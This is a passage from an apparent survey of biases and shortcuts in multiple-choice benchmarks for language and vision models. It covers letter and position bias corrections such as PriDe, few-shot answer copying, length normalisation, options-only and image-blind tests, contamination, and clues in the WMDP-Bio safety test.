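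Later work casts doubt on this separation. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, shuffled the options together with their letters and found that the change in bias varied too widely between models to rule out an effect of position. They also replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order. The bias persisted and changed unpredictably when they shuffled either the symbols or the option texts. Removing the letters, as Zheng and colleagues did, also changes how the evaluator reads the answer, so it doesn't isolate the letters' effect either.

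Small changes to the format can reorder a leaderboard. Among the 11 models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, some moved by as many as eight places when the option symbols, the position of the correct answers or the scoring method changed. They recommend showing the model all the options but ranking the option texts, rather than the letters, by probability adjusted for length. This reduced the bias but generally lowered accuracy.

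### Dividing out the preference

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, PriDe, works without separating letters from positions. It treats the probability that a model gives to a letter as the product of two parts: a prior for that letter in its usual place, and a belief about the option text beside it. The product is then rescaled so that the probabilities of all the letters add up to 1. PriDe estimates the prior and divides it out in five steps:

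1. Draw a small random sample of the items, such as 5%.
2. Give the model each sampled item *k* times, rotating the *k* option texts so that each one stands beside each letter once.
3. For each letter, average the log-probabilities over the *k* rotations. Exponentiate the averages and rescale them to add up to 1, which gives the prior for that item.
4. Average the priors over the sampled items.
5. Give the model each remaining item once, in its original order. Divide each letter's probability by its average prior and take the letter with the largest result.

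The third step works because each letter is paired with each text once. The texts therefore contribute the same amount to each letter's average, and any difference between the letters must come from the prior. For the sampled items, PriDe averages each option's probability over the rotations and chooses the option with the highest average.

Suppose the average prior is 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D, and the model gives these letters probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10 on a new item. Without correction, it would answer A. Dividing each probability by its letter's prior gives 1.00, 0.83, 1.25 and 1.00, so the corrected answer is C, the only letter the model gave more probability than usual.

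None of these steps uses the answer key. With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs only 15% more model calls than an ordinary test, while rotating every item needs four times as many. PriDe reduced bias and usually raised accuracy a little. It mostly changed answers the model had low confidence in, typically to the option that had ranked second. Priors estimated in one subject area worked reasonably well in others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different.

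PriDe needs the model's probabilities or an approximation of them from many sampled answers, which Zheng and colleagues used for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also assumes that the order of the options doesn't affect the model's underlying probabilities for their content, and it applies the average prior from a sample of items to all the others.

*RBCorr* (2026) uses the simpler premise that an unbiased model should give every possible response the same average log-probability. It measures the differences between the averages and corrects for them. This requires an answer key in which each response is correct equally often. If 40% of the correct answers were D, even an unbiased model would give D a higher average, and the correction would remove some of the preference for D that came from answering correctly. PriDe avoids this problem by rotating the options.

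Another approach first measures a model's preference for certain answer positions, then places the correct answers in the positions it is least likely to pick when guessing. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) estimates this preference from repeated prompts with no meaningful content. In a preliminary experiment, Claude 3 Haiku's MMLU score fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when the correct answers were moved to the positions it chose least often.

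Such a drop overstates how much of the original score came from luck, because placing keys in unpopular positions penalises a guesser for preferring other letters. If the probability of placing the key at letter *j* is proportional to 1/π_j, a guesser's expected score is *k* divided by the sum of the 1/π_j. For the prior of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, that is 19%, compared with 25% on a balanced test.

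*SCOPE* also reports that Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.1% without option labels and 64.6% with shuffled options, but 23.8% with both changes. A mismatch between the shuffled options and the answer key is a more likely explanation for this chance-level score than the loss of a shortcut, because a model that knows the subject should still do better than chance after both changes.

### Current models and reasoning

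The models in the work on PriDe and Nvr-X are now several years old. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the answer-moving test on eight newer models. Each figure below is the gap in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst position for the correct answer. The first two columns are for models that answered directly, and the last two are for models that reasoned before answering.

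| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, 5 examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Reasoning before answering reduced the gap for most models, probably because a model that has worked out an answer has less need to guess. GPT-5.2 was an exception. Reasoning didn't change its gap when the prompt had no examples, and widened it from 2.2 to 8.1 points when there were five. The paper concludes that larger models and reasoning greatly reduce the problem, which fits the other models better than GPT-5.2.

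The paper also describes models as nearly immune to this bias in "thinking" mode, where they produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. However, it tested that mode only on the two DeepSeek models, and V4 had little bias even without it. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found much less benefit from reasoning when they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to think step by step, which lowered its standard deviation of recalls on MMLU only from 5.5 to 4.5.

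Low bias in English doesn't guarantee low bias in other languages. When the models reasoned before answering, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic, compared with 2.9 in English. DeepSeek-V4's largest gap in any of the five languages was 3.4 points. The tests in other languages used only 1,425 questions each, but that is far too many for chance to produce a gap of 20 points.

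The letters always stayed in alphabetical order, so these results can't separate letter preference from position preference either. The distinction matters little for a benchmark whose correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. A strong model's average score would barely change because of a gap of one or two points. Small models that answer without reasoning still need to be checked for these preferences, especially when the prompt contains examples.

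### Copying the examples in the prompt

Many evaluations put a few solved items before the real question to show the model the format. These examples can also suggest an answer. If the correct answer to every example is C, a model may choose C for the next question too.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built a test that isolates such cues. NonsenseQA has 1,000 items made of random words. Each question has five to twenty words and is followed by four options of one to six words each. One option, chosen at random, counts as correct. Because the questions have no meaning, the expected score is 25%. Nowak and colleagues gave 13 open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters five examples in the prompt and moved the correct answers from position to position. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 95.4% and Nemotron-Cascade-8B 95.2%, while the lowest average was 40.3%.

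These scores depend on how the test moved the correct answers. In each run, the correct answer was in the same position in all five examples and every test item, so copying the examples gave a perfect score. With meaningless questions, that pattern was the only useful information in the prompt, and following it was sensible. The written reasoning of GPT-OSS sometimes referred directly to the earlier answers. The result shows that models can pick up a pattern in the correct answers, but it doesn't measure an innate preference for a letter or how much copying raises an ordinary benchmark score.

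According to the paper's appendix, all the models scored about 25% when the keys had random positions. Its detailed results seem to contradict this, because a column for the original order shows scores from 34% to 99%. The averages in that table fit four runs in total, so the "original" column may be one of the four moved runs.

Nowak and colleagues propose a protocol that makes the pattern harder to copy. It replaces the letters with identical dashes and has the model write out its chosen option in full. A small embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers to compare their meaning, then finds the option closest to the response. Under this protocol, the averages on NonsenseQA ranged from 26.8% to 54.0%. Requiring the full text reduced the copying more than replacing the letters did.

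An experiment on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, gives a better idea of the effect on real items. Nowak and colleagues ran it both with the examples' keys moved to match the test items and with the examples unchanged. The figures are accuracies averaged over the original order and the runs with moved keys.

| Model | Letters, examples moved | Letters, examples left alone | Full text, examples moved | Full text, examples left alone |
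|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 44.7% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 84.8% | 74.1% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.7% | 73.7% | 72.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.3% | 83.6% | 84.6% | 84.4% |

Matching the examples to the test items raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by nine points when it answered with letters, but barely raised it when the model wrote out the option. On a real benchmark, where the correct letters in the examples vary and so form no perfect pattern, the model scored similarly in both formats.

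The protocol cut the variance between runs to about a third, averaged over five real benchmarks and all 13 models. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per item, it barely reduced the variance, and GPT-OSS-20B's average fell from 54.8% to 42.8%. Some of that drop may come from losing a shortcut, and some from the extra work of reproducing an option and matching it to the list. The options also still appear in an order, so models can still favor the first or last one.

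Alzahrani and colleagues ran a related test in which all five examples in the prompt had the same correct letter, while the test questions kept their original answers. They report large drops, such as phi-2 falling from 56.8% to between 36.7% and 41.7%. However, the 56.8% appears to cover all of MMLU, while the lower scores cover only three difficult subjects, on which phi-2 had scored 37.6% without any examples. The choice of subjects probably explains most of the drop.

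### Short and common option texts

An evaluator can avoid letters by ranking whole option texts by probability, but this favors certain texts. The usual score is the sum of the log-probabilities of an option's tokens. Each log-probability is zero or less, so an extra token almost always lowers the sum. Suppose one option has two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and another has six tokens with probability 0.7 each. With natural logarithms, the sums are −1.39 and −2.14, so the short option wins. Dividing the same sums by the number of tokens gives −0.69 and −0.36, so the long option wins.

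This division, called *length normalisation*, remains common. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, uses it for open models so that brief answers such as "(0,0)" don't gain an advantage just for being short. For closed models, whose probabilities are unavailable, it uses the written answer instead. But *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that normalisation often over-corrects and favours long answers. One reason could be that the later tokens of a long phrase tend to be easy to predict from the earlier ones, which raises the phrase's average.

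Oostermeijer's alternative, *Bayesian accuracy*, computes the probability of each option from the model's scores and an explicit prior over answer lengths. This removes any linear effect of length, where each extra token changes the log-score by the same amount on average. It needs no further runs of the model, and it showed less length bias than either the plain sum or the normalised score across the benchmarks tested. Test designers can also avoid the problem by making all the options equally long. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the numerical precision of their own weights, uses options such as "16-bit" that all have the same number of tokens.

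A model can also prefer options of a certain length, apart from any effect of length on the scoring calculation. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that models that read both images and text favored longer options. In 200 image questions where the correct option was short and a wrong one was long, the preference for the long one appeared in the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, well before it produced an answer. Such a preference can raise or lower a score, depending on whether the correct options tend to be longer. Length is one of several clues that option texts can contain.

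Common phrases have a similar advantage to short ones. A model may give "water" a higher probability than "brine" after almost any question because the word is more frequent. The standard correction compares an option's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:".

corrected score = log P(option | question) − log P(option | neutral prompt)

If "water" has probability 0.01 after the neutral prompt and 0.02 after the question, the question has doubled it. If "brine" rises from 0.0005 to 0.004, the question has multiplied it by eight. "Water" therefore has the higher plain score, but "brine" has the higher corrected score. The correction applies the idea behind PriDe to the answer texts instead of the letters. The result depends on the choice of neutral prompt, and the correction can give too much weight to a rare phrase whose probability rises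 from almost nothing.

Another problem is that one answer can have several wordings. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, examine the idea that a model splits its probability between words such as "bath" and "bathtub", so the listed option gets only part of the probability for that answer. This idea motivated several of the normalisation methods. As the paper's title indicates, giving the listed options more probability doesn't reliably make the model choose the right one.

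### The most frequent answer in open tasks

Open tasks have no letters or positions, but some answers are more common than others. A guesser who always gives the most frequent answer gets a score equal to that answer's share of the items. A guesser who also reads the first few words of each question can do better by giving the most frequent answer to that type of question.

Early tests of visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture, had very high baselines for guessing the most common answer. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal et al., 2017) reported that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" in the first large VQA dataset, and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. People wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, so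 they seldom asked about things that weren't there.

To remove this advantage, Goyal and colleagues had workers find a second, similar picture for each question, with a different answer. A question about whether a cat is visible might then go with one picture that has a cat and one that doesn't. A model that ignores the picture, such as one that always answers "yes", gives the same answer both times, so it scores no more than 50% on the paired items. The workers couldn't find a second picture for every question, and some answers remained more common than others in the dataset overall, so the pairing reduced the advantage of always giving the most frequent answer but didn't eliminate it.

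## Answering from the options alone

A model can guess better from the wording of an item's options than by favoring one letter or one common answer, because test writers tend to word correct answers differently from wrong ones. Such a difference creates a *shortcut*, a way to reach the credited answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Evaluators look for shortcuts with an *options-only test*, in which they delete the question and have the model pick from the options alone. If the options contain no clues, the model should score at chance level.

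### How options give the answer away

Some answer options contain clues that a model can use without knowing the subject. Chandak and colleagues reprint a biology item from MMLU-Pro in which the correct option lists six parts of a cell and each of the nine distractors lists three. In a chemistry item from the same benchmark, nine options end in "J/K" and the correct one is "0" with no unit.

The correct option may also be the odd one out. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes an item from ARC, a set of school science questions, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. This was correct because the question was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction. When the researchers replaced the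 car engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle and got the item wrong.

Style can be a clue to the true answers across a whole benchmark. *judging by the cover*, an online demonstration of the clues in TruthfulQA, reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Suppose a test pairs one true answer with one false answer, and whether one opens with a negation is independent of whether the other does. Exactly one of the two then opens with a negation in 28% of pairs, and that answer is true in 84% of those pairs. A guesser that picks the answer with the negation in those pairs and chooses at random in the rest scores about 60% instead of 50%.

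Other clues help only a model that knows something about the subject. It can discard distractors that are false whatever the question is, such as a food chain in which rabbits eat mice. It can also guess the question from the options and then answer it, for example when the options mention GLUT4, insulin and hexokinase, as in the MMLU item on glucose.

*Working backwards* requires both the question and the options. Suppose a question asks which x satisfies x³ + 2x = 33 and offers 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model can try each number in the equation and stop at 3, even if it can't solve cubic equations. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, report seeing models use this tactic on their own economics benchmark. An options-only test can't detect it because the test leaves out the question.

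### What a model can learn from the options

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. If a benchmark had its own training questions, they used those. Otherwise, they trained the model on half of the test and measured its accuracy on the other half. The last column of the table below shows their results corrected for chance.

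| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy without the question | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, revised version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned subset of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

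Adding distractors to an item lowers the chance level but can introduce new clues to the answer. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to expand MMLU's four options to ten. The chance-corrected score without the question is almost twice as high on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU, but MMLU-Pro also has different questions, so the added distractors may not explain all of the difference. On an imitation of MMLU whose questions and options all came from a language model, the trained classifier reached 61%.

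These raw accuracies include lucky guesses, so they can't be a lower bound on the share of items that a model can solve without the question, although Chandak and colleagues describe them that way. For example, a classifier that solved 34% of MMLU-Pro and guessed blindly among ten options on the rest would score 41%.

Even the figure of 34% assumes that the clues in an item either determine the answer or don't help at all. If the clues instead always narrowed the choice, to two options on half the items and to three on the other half, guessing among those would score 42%, even though the clues wouldn't determine the answer to any item. Apart from sampling error, the accuracies are still a lower bound on the score of the best possible options-only classifier, since a better one might find clues that this one missed.

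When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with the options from MMLU-Pro, without training it on the task, it scored 23%, or 14% after correction for chance. A prompted model can use only its general knowledge and tendencies, plus any test items it has memorized. A trained model can also learn regularities of the particular benchmark, such as a tendency for correct answers to be long. The prompted score is therefore closer to what an ordinary model could gain from clues in the options, while the trained score shows how much a model can gain after training on similar items.

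A benchmark can pass a check with prompted models and still contain many clues to the correct answers. GoldenSwag's makers selected its items to reduce the problems of HellaSwag, and without the context, prompted models do score lower on it than on HellaSwag. But the trained classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag, six points higher than on HellaSwag.

Larger models can score highly without being trained on the clues in the options. *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models using prompts alone. Qwen2-72B scored 48.8% on MMLU without the questions, ten points above the much smaller model that Chandak and colleagues had trained. Scores were close to chance in subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options are all numbers or all variants of true and false.

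Cao and colleagues attribute most of this success to *contamination*, the presence of test items in a model's training data. Shuffling the options barely changed the models' average on the harder part of ARC, which moved from 38.4% to 38.2%. They then kept each correct answer but replaced its distractors with wrong options from other items in the same subject, which cut Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU from 48.8% to 35.3%. They argue that a model that picked the correct answer simply because it was more popular would still pick it among the new distractors, so the model must have remembered the original set of options.

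However, replacing the distractors also removes other clues. A car engine is no longer the odd one out if the new distractors have nothing to do with kitchens, and a mixed set of options makes the question harder to guess. The drop therefore shows that the combination of options matters, but not that memory is the reason.

A second experiment shows that contamination can greatly raise options-only scores. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on MMLU items from 15 subjects, and its options-only score in those subjects rose from 30.8% to 63.1%. In 15 subjects not included in the training, the score rose from 27.7% to 36.5%. This smaller rise suggests that the model also learned clues that carry over from one subject to another. These results do not establish how much of Qwen2-72B's score came from memory, because its training data is not public.

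### Answering without the image

Evaluators can run a similar check on benchmarks with images by removing the image but keeping the question and any options. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models this way on six benchmarks, without telling the models that anything was missing. The models often described the absent image in confident detail. On average, they kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images, and the share was highest on medical benchmarks.

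These shares look more alarming than they are because they are not corrected for chance. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about scans. A model that scores 70% with the scans would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random, since guessing would score about 50%. Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to calculate corrected shares for three other benchmarks. MMMU-Pro has four options per question, and the other two have five.

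| Benchmark | Model | Without image | With image | Share kept | Share kept, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
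| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The paper states that every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro's figures contradict this on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, perhaps because they come from a separate run. A quarter to a half of the corrected score is still a lot to earn without images on a test of vision.

The wording of the prompt also affects the result. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three of these benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing openly. They acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism, and a model told to guess may just answer more cautiously. Either way, a blind test that uses such a prompt can underestimate how many questions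 a model can answer without the image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a four-option test on chest X-rays, with the images removed. On unseen test questions, it beat every leading multimodal model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The public training set has 573,000 questions, from which a model can learn how the benchmark's writers phrase true and false findings. The radiologists had no such practice, so we can't infer much from the comparison about their skill at reading X-rays. But since a model could score this well without seeing the images, a high score on ReXVQA is not evidence of being able to read X-rays.

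To repair the other benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. Only 23–26% of the questions survived. This rule deletes too many questions, because models can often guess correctly by luck. On five-option questions, at least one of three independent random guessers is right 49% of the time. The rule also keeps the questions that the models guess wrong without the image. After the cleaning, GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from random guessing. They recommend using the cleaned sets only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

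A blind test doesn't reveal whether a model answered from general knowledge or from patterns in the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a check that separates the two:

1. Split the test into five parts at random.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and answers in four parts, without images.
3. Measure its score on the fifth part, and repeat until each part has had its turn.
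4. Subtract the score that the same model had before this training.

The difference estimates how much the model learned from the test's own patterns. Brown and colleagues ran the check with Qwen2-7B. The score for multiple-choice items is the average probability the model gave to the correct option, while the score for numerical items reflects how close the answer came to the correct value.

| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Change in points |
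|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (depth, counting and position in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| Video-MME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench build their questions from templates, which produce strong patterns in the answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In 60 of the 64 CV-Bench questions that compare the depth of books and another object, the books are closer.

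MMMU shows almost no learnable pattern, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that models answer MMMU questions from knowledge acquired in pretraining. Rebalancing the answers wouldn't fix this, since many of the questions don't need the image. A small change on this check also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is free of learnable patterns, because a stronger model might find some that Qwen2-7B missed.

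Brown and colleagues then used hand-written rules to remove 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, mostly ones with predictable answers. They tested LLaVA-Video-7B on the remaining questions, before and after training it on 10,000 questions generated from the same templates.

| LLaVA-Video-7B | Original, with video | Original, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
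| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |

On the original benchmark, training raised the score without video by almost as much as the score with video, so most of the apparent progress in spatial reasoning didn't require the video. The trained model's advantage from seeing the video grew from 12.4 points on the original benchmark to 16.7 on the debiased version. Removing the same number of questions at random left the advantage at 12.4. Debiasing barely changed the untrained model's advantage, which fits the idea that it had not yet learned the patterns.

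The blind score of 32.0 suggests that the debiased version still contains clues, and Brown and colleagues did not repeat their five-part check on it. The debiased version also has a different mix of questions, because the rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

Careful question writing and open-ended answers can bring the blind score close to zero. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) presents 522 questions about what an image or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The model writes its own answer, and a language model checks it against criteria written by people. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, while people scored 93.1%. It answered only four questions correctly in all three blind attempts. Most blind successes were on questions with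 two possible answers, where a guess has about a 50% chance of being right even in an open format. Three rounds of human review cut the benchmark from 3,466 draft questions to 522, so the open format may not be the only reason for the low blind score.

### Whether models use the clues

The main objection to blind and options-only tests is that a model that can exploit clues in the options may not do so when it also sees the question. A student who knows the answer has no reason to compare the lengths of the options. High accuracy without the question therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the question when it has one.

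TruthfulQA became a test case for this objection in January 2025. In the old multiple-choice version, each item had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, many of which were paraphrases of each other. A test-taker could rule those out together and choose the option that differed. TurnTrout (2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question.

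Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom had helped create the benchmark, responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that offers one correct and one wrong answer, as similar as possible in length and format. Models' scores on the two versions were highly correlated, and nearly all models did better on the new one. They argue that capable models should have done better on the old version if models had been using the extra options as clues. They concluded that past results were probably valid, but recommended the new version in case future models learn to use those clues.

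The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the chance level rose from about 20% to 50%. A model that knows the answer to 60% of the items would score 80% on the new version if it guessed the rest. On the old version, which had five options, the same model would score 76% (60% + 10% + 6%) if it used the odd-one-out clue to answer a quarter of the items it didn't know and guessed blindly on the others. It would do better on the new version despite having gained from the clue on the old one, so the comparison rules out heavy use of the clue but not moderate use. The revision also left some clues in place, since the classifier from Chandak and colleagues reached 83% on it without the questions.

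Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested the objection more directly. They searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions in which the correct answer to each closely matches a distractor of the other. They then gave both questions in a pair the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", with a different option correct for each question. A model that ignores the question scores 50%, just as a model that ignores the picture does on the paired pictures of Goyal and colleagues.

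Twelve models kept almost the same ranking on these 820 questions as on the original benchmarks. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. If there were no ties, only four of the 66 pairs of models changed order with five examples, and three with ten. No model's rank depended mainly on clues in the options. But the ranking would also have stayed the same if the clues had raised every model's score by a similar amount, so the result doesn't show that the original scores were accurate. The models date from before long reasoning became normal.

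Balepur and colleagues examined models that reason before they answer. They gave 12 models 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question. All the models scored well above chance when they saw only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was absent. Reasoning therefore mostly helps models answer the question rather than exploit the options.

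On SuperGPQA, some models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored about the same with or without the question when they answered without reasoning. Their normal scores could have come largely from clues in the options. With reasoning, the gap between scores with and without the question widened noticeably.

The researchers also read 180 pieces of reasoning that three of the models wrote when answering ARC items without seeing the questions. Some relied on shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false options, looked for a pattern among the options or tried to reconstruct the question. The reconstructed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, but only 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Relying on shallow clues roughly halved the odds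 of a correct answer, after allowing for the other strategies.

Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without the question is not always a flaw, since it often draws on knowledge that the test is meant to measure. However, models may have seen these public questions in training, so they could be partly remembering a question when they reconstruct it. Their written reasoning also may not reflect how they reached their answers. The researchers checked that the reasoning matched the chosen option and mentioned clues they had planted, but they treat it as only "soft evidence".

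Even if a model uses its knowledge to eliminate distractors, its score may overstate how well it would answer without options. Raman and colleagues measured this by testing 25 open models on questions whose answers a program can check. In one condition, the model reasoned and answered without options. In the second, it saw the options from the start, and in the third, it saw them only after reasoning.

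All the models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw the options from the start than when they gave free answers. Lucky guesses explain about 10 of those points for a model that scores 60% with free answers, but most reasoning models gained more than luck would give them. Calculating a wrong answer and picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

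The third condition gives a stricter test. Raman and colleagues counted an item as solved if the model was right either in its free answer or after it saw the options late. This favours the late condition by giving the model two chances, but the three largest models without built-in reasoning still did better when they had the options from the start. The Qwen3 reasoning models did too, by a wider margin, when the researchers switched off their reasoning after revealing the options.

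The other reasoning models did better under the late condition, but they may still have used clues in the options. Their reasoning couldn't be switched off, so they reasoned again after seeing the options. The stricter test therefore shows that some models benefit from seeing the options early, but it is inconclusive for the rest.

The answer options may help a model by giving it clues or letting it work backwards from them. They may also help it notice a mistake. Chandak and colleagues observed that models often solve the problem first and try again if their answer isn't on the list. People who ask open questions don't supply a list, so however the model used the options, its score is too high as a measure of how well it answers such questions.

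This partly answers the objection. Clues in the options don't seem to decide how models rank, at least among older models, but seeing the options raised the scores of some of the strongest open models of 2025 by more than luck can explain. An options-only test can't measure that gain, because it counts clues that a model might not use when it also has the question, and it can't detect working backwards from the options.

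### A test of hazardous knowledge

Clues in the options make a model look more capable than it is on most benchmarks, and on a safety test they can make a harmless model look dangerous. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered such material out of the training data of open models, and a low score on WMDP-Bio is evidence that the filter worked.

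*Deep Ignorance* found that three models all correctly answered 405 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions (31.8%) from the options alone. If each question has four options, three independent blind guessers would all be right on only about 20 questions, so luck explains little of this result. A model with no hazardous knowledge would score about 49% if it used clues in the options to answer those 405 questions and guessed on the rest. To avoid mistaking the use of such clues for hazardous knowledge, the paper introduces WMDP-Bio Robust, a subset containing only the other 868 questions.

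A score near 25% on that subset is good evidence that a model can't pick out the correct answers to these questions, provided that the grader read its responses correctly and the model was trying. The model could still know a few of the answers. If it knew 35 of the 868 and guessed the rest, it would average 28%, which is about as high as blind guessing is likely to score.

The filtering may also have removed questions that reveal real knowledge. If the three models used knowledge of biology to rule out false options, or guessed the question from its options, then some of the 405 removed questions were valid tests. Removing them could make a model that retains that knowledge appear to know less than it does. In a safety test, underestimating a model's knowledge is more dangerous than overestimating it, so developers have reason to report scores on the removed and remaining questions separately.

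A chance-level score also doesn't show what a model could do with help, because the questions test what it knows unaided. The model might still be able to use a paper given in the prompt or found with a search tool, and someone with the weights of an open model could train it further on the missing material. Using a supplied paper, searching for one and further training each need a separate test.

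## Test designs that make guessing unprofitable

Test designers can reduce how much guessing raises scores by changing the options, the scoring rule or the answer format. Each change affects some guessers more than others. For example, a design that lowers the score from random guessing may not affect a model that uses clues in the wording. Some designs also deny models credit for items they can solve.

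### More options

Adding options is the simplest change. The chance level falls from 25% with four options to 10% with ten and 5% with twenty, so the first added options bring most of the benefit. The benefit also depends on the quality of the new distractors. If a model can rule out six of an item's nine distractors as absurd, it has the same 25% chance of a lucky guess as on an ordinary four-option item. Extra distractors can also contain clues to the answer, which may partly explain why a small trained model scored 41% on MMLU-Pro without the questions.

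In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) audited 12 benchmarks for such faults, using up to 1,000 items from each. Language models checked every item against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. For example, wrong options should be plausible, and only one option should be correct. The researchers also checked revised versions of two benchmarks to see whether the revisions had worked.

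MMLU-Pro's machine-written distractors made the test harder, partly because some of them were correct. Of its items, 22% had a correct distractor, compared with 10% in MMLU, and 17% had implausible distractors, compared with 7%. In one item, on how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the marked answer is "zero", but a language model had added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing.

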